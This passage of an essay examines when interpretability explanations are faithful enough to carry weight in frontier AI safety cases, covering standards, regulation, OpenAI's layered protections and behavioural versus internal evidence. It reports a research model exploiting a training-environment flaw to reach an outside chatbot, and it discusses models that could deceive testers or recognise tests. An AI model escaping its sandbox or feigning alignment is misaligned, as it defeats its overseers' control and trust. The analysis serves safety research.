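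The case must also anchor a simplification in evidence and explain where that evidence came from and why it is trustworthy, which Barrett and colleagues call tethering. They also warn about "pathological coherence", in which a case is coherent only because it omits awkward facts or draws the boundary of the system too narrowly. An interpretability researcher could do this unintentionally by reporting a circuit's score only on the prompts used to find it.

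One useful tool is a register of what the decision-maker doesn't understand. Each entry records how well the decision-maker understands an item and whether the decision depends on understanding it. If it doesn't, recording the gap is enough. If it does, the decision-maker has to close the gap, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide.

The residual belongs in this register. Someone who uses an explanation only to choose better tests can record the residual as "not understood, decision does not depend on it". Someone who claims that the network contains no harmful mechanism can't, because the mechanism might be in the residual. So the same explanation can be accurate enough for choosing tests but not for ruling out a harmful mechanism.

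This also suggests a more precise definition of "true enough" than Barrett and colleagues give. A simplification is true enough if its error couldn't change the decision. In the earlier example, the margin is 6, so a simplification that shifts the score by at most 4 is true enough, but one that might shift it by 8 is not. If nobody can state a margin, whether a simplification is true enough is a matter of judgement.

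Barrett and colleagues regard a good safety case as necessary but not sufficient evidence that people understand a system, because developers work under time pressure and AI can now produce documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them. They therefore propose that decision-makers show they can explain the case, reason through it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. They suspect that prediction will be particularly important, but they haven't yet tried the tests they designed.

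### No published numerical threshold

No published standard specifies how closely an explanation must match a network before a safety case can rely on it. There is also no standard for how much safety work frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) needs overall, so developers have to decide for themselves. Barrett and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software set the rigour required for a given level of risk.

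Regulation doesn't settle how close the match must be. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires certain systems to be transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The accompanying guidance acknowledges that the Act does not make clear what level of transparency this requires. American consumer-finance rules are more specific in that a lender that refuses credit because of someone's spending must identify the behaviour that led to the refusal. But this rule covers individual decisions and sets no figure for how faithful the explanation must be.

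*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is the closest thing to a specification for internal evidence. Its eight requirements include having experts in the field where the system will be used define the safety properties, having technical auditors locate and validate the relevant circuits, and checking that any correction lasts and has no harmful side effects. Auditors should also translate their explanations into the experts' concepts and estimate how much those explanations cover.

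According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight: finding circuits automatically in large models, and translating them faithfully with measured coverage. The second failure matters most for absence claims, since without a coverage figure nobody knows how large the unexplained part is. Even a reliable figure wouldn't be enough, because knowing that an explanation covers 95% of a network's behaviour doesn't establish what the other 5% can do.

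Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI depart from established practice because developers justify a model's safety only after building it. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in testing. A safety case should therefore begin with the possible hazards, cover the system until its retirement, and record how the developer reduced each risk.

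An explanation of the finished weights is the kind of after-the-fact evidence they criticise. Their approach would favour using interpretability earlier, for example to choose between training methods, and repeating the analysis after every update. That is good advice, because an explanation of one checkpoint may be out of date by the next. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's networks changed substantially while their training loss stayed flat.

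They also describe the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires whoever owns the risk to keep reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Applied to explanations, this principle might never produce a fixed threshold, but it would require a developer to justify not seeking a better explanation. A developer who claims that a particular mechanism is absent still has to account for the residual, even if the development process was careful, because training decisions make some mechanisms less likely without revealing which ones the network learned.

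### What developers rely on now

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

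OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes four layers of protection:

- training the model to behave as intended
- sandboxing, which restricts what the model can reach
- safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions
- monitoring.

According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an OpenAI model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm.

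As described, none of these layers needs a theory of the weights. The monitoring uses the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and OpenAI checks how easy each model is to monitor. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. But written reasoning is still an output of the network, and monitoring it doesn't establish whether it matches the underlying computation.

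In September, this approach caught a research model using a flaw in its training environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, without anyone having to identify the weights responsible. A person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. Detecting the incident didn't show that the model had no other way out, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two further barriers.

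Developers also publish system cards, which report a model's abilities and the results of its safety evaluations. Feakins and colleagues see the cards as an implicit record of which risks a developer has reduced and which it has accepted. The evidence they mention is behavioural, such as tests of whether a model will give out information useful for making weapons.

Internal evidence has a clearer role in plans than in decisions. Anthropic's 2024 *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* includes a sketch based on mechanistic interpretability, but Feakins and colleagues describe the sketches in this literature as theoretical. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the interpretability company Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will evaluate its models and safeguards from within. This arrangement gives interpretability researchers access,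 but it doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular standard for their explanations.

### Which evidence should carry the weight

Some researchers think behavioural evidence can't be enough. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Interpretability as Alignment* that governance must be able to verify a system's internal alignment, not only its compliant behaviour. The strongest reason is deception. Barez and colleagues point out that standard safety training and adversarial testing are not robust against a model that appears aligned while pursuing other goals. More tests from the same distribution wouldn't help if the model can recognise them. Barez and colleagues also warn that guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, which is a reason to aim for a complete account of the mechanisms, which they call ambitious interpretability.

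Absence claims should require near-complete understanding, unless testers can prove that the residual is too weak to cause the harm. But requiring it for every use of interpretability would exclude useful evidence. A partial explanation can lead testers to a failure they would otherwise have missed, and once they reproduce the failure, it no longer matters whether the explanation was complete. Barez and colleagues call work on such practical tasks "pragmatic interpretability", and they expect mechanistic and behavioural evidence to complement each other.

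The argument for relying mainly on behavioural evidence is that its assumptions are fewer and easier to state. A failure count doesn't depend on which components a researcher chose to compare, or on what they substituted for the ablated ones. It is also the more direct measurement for failures common enough to appear in tests. No explanation of a large model currently gives a better bound on the failure rate than 10,000 tests without a failure, so for now a safety case that has to state a failure rate should take it from testing.

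Behavioural tests alone can't support claims of very low failure rates. If a claim requires fewer than one failure in a billion uses, running 3 billion tests without a failure may be impractical, and a partial explanation of the model can't replace the missing tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities. Until someone can bound the residual in a frontier model, a developer facing such a requirement has to either restrict what the model can access, so that a failure would do less harm, or make a weaker claim.
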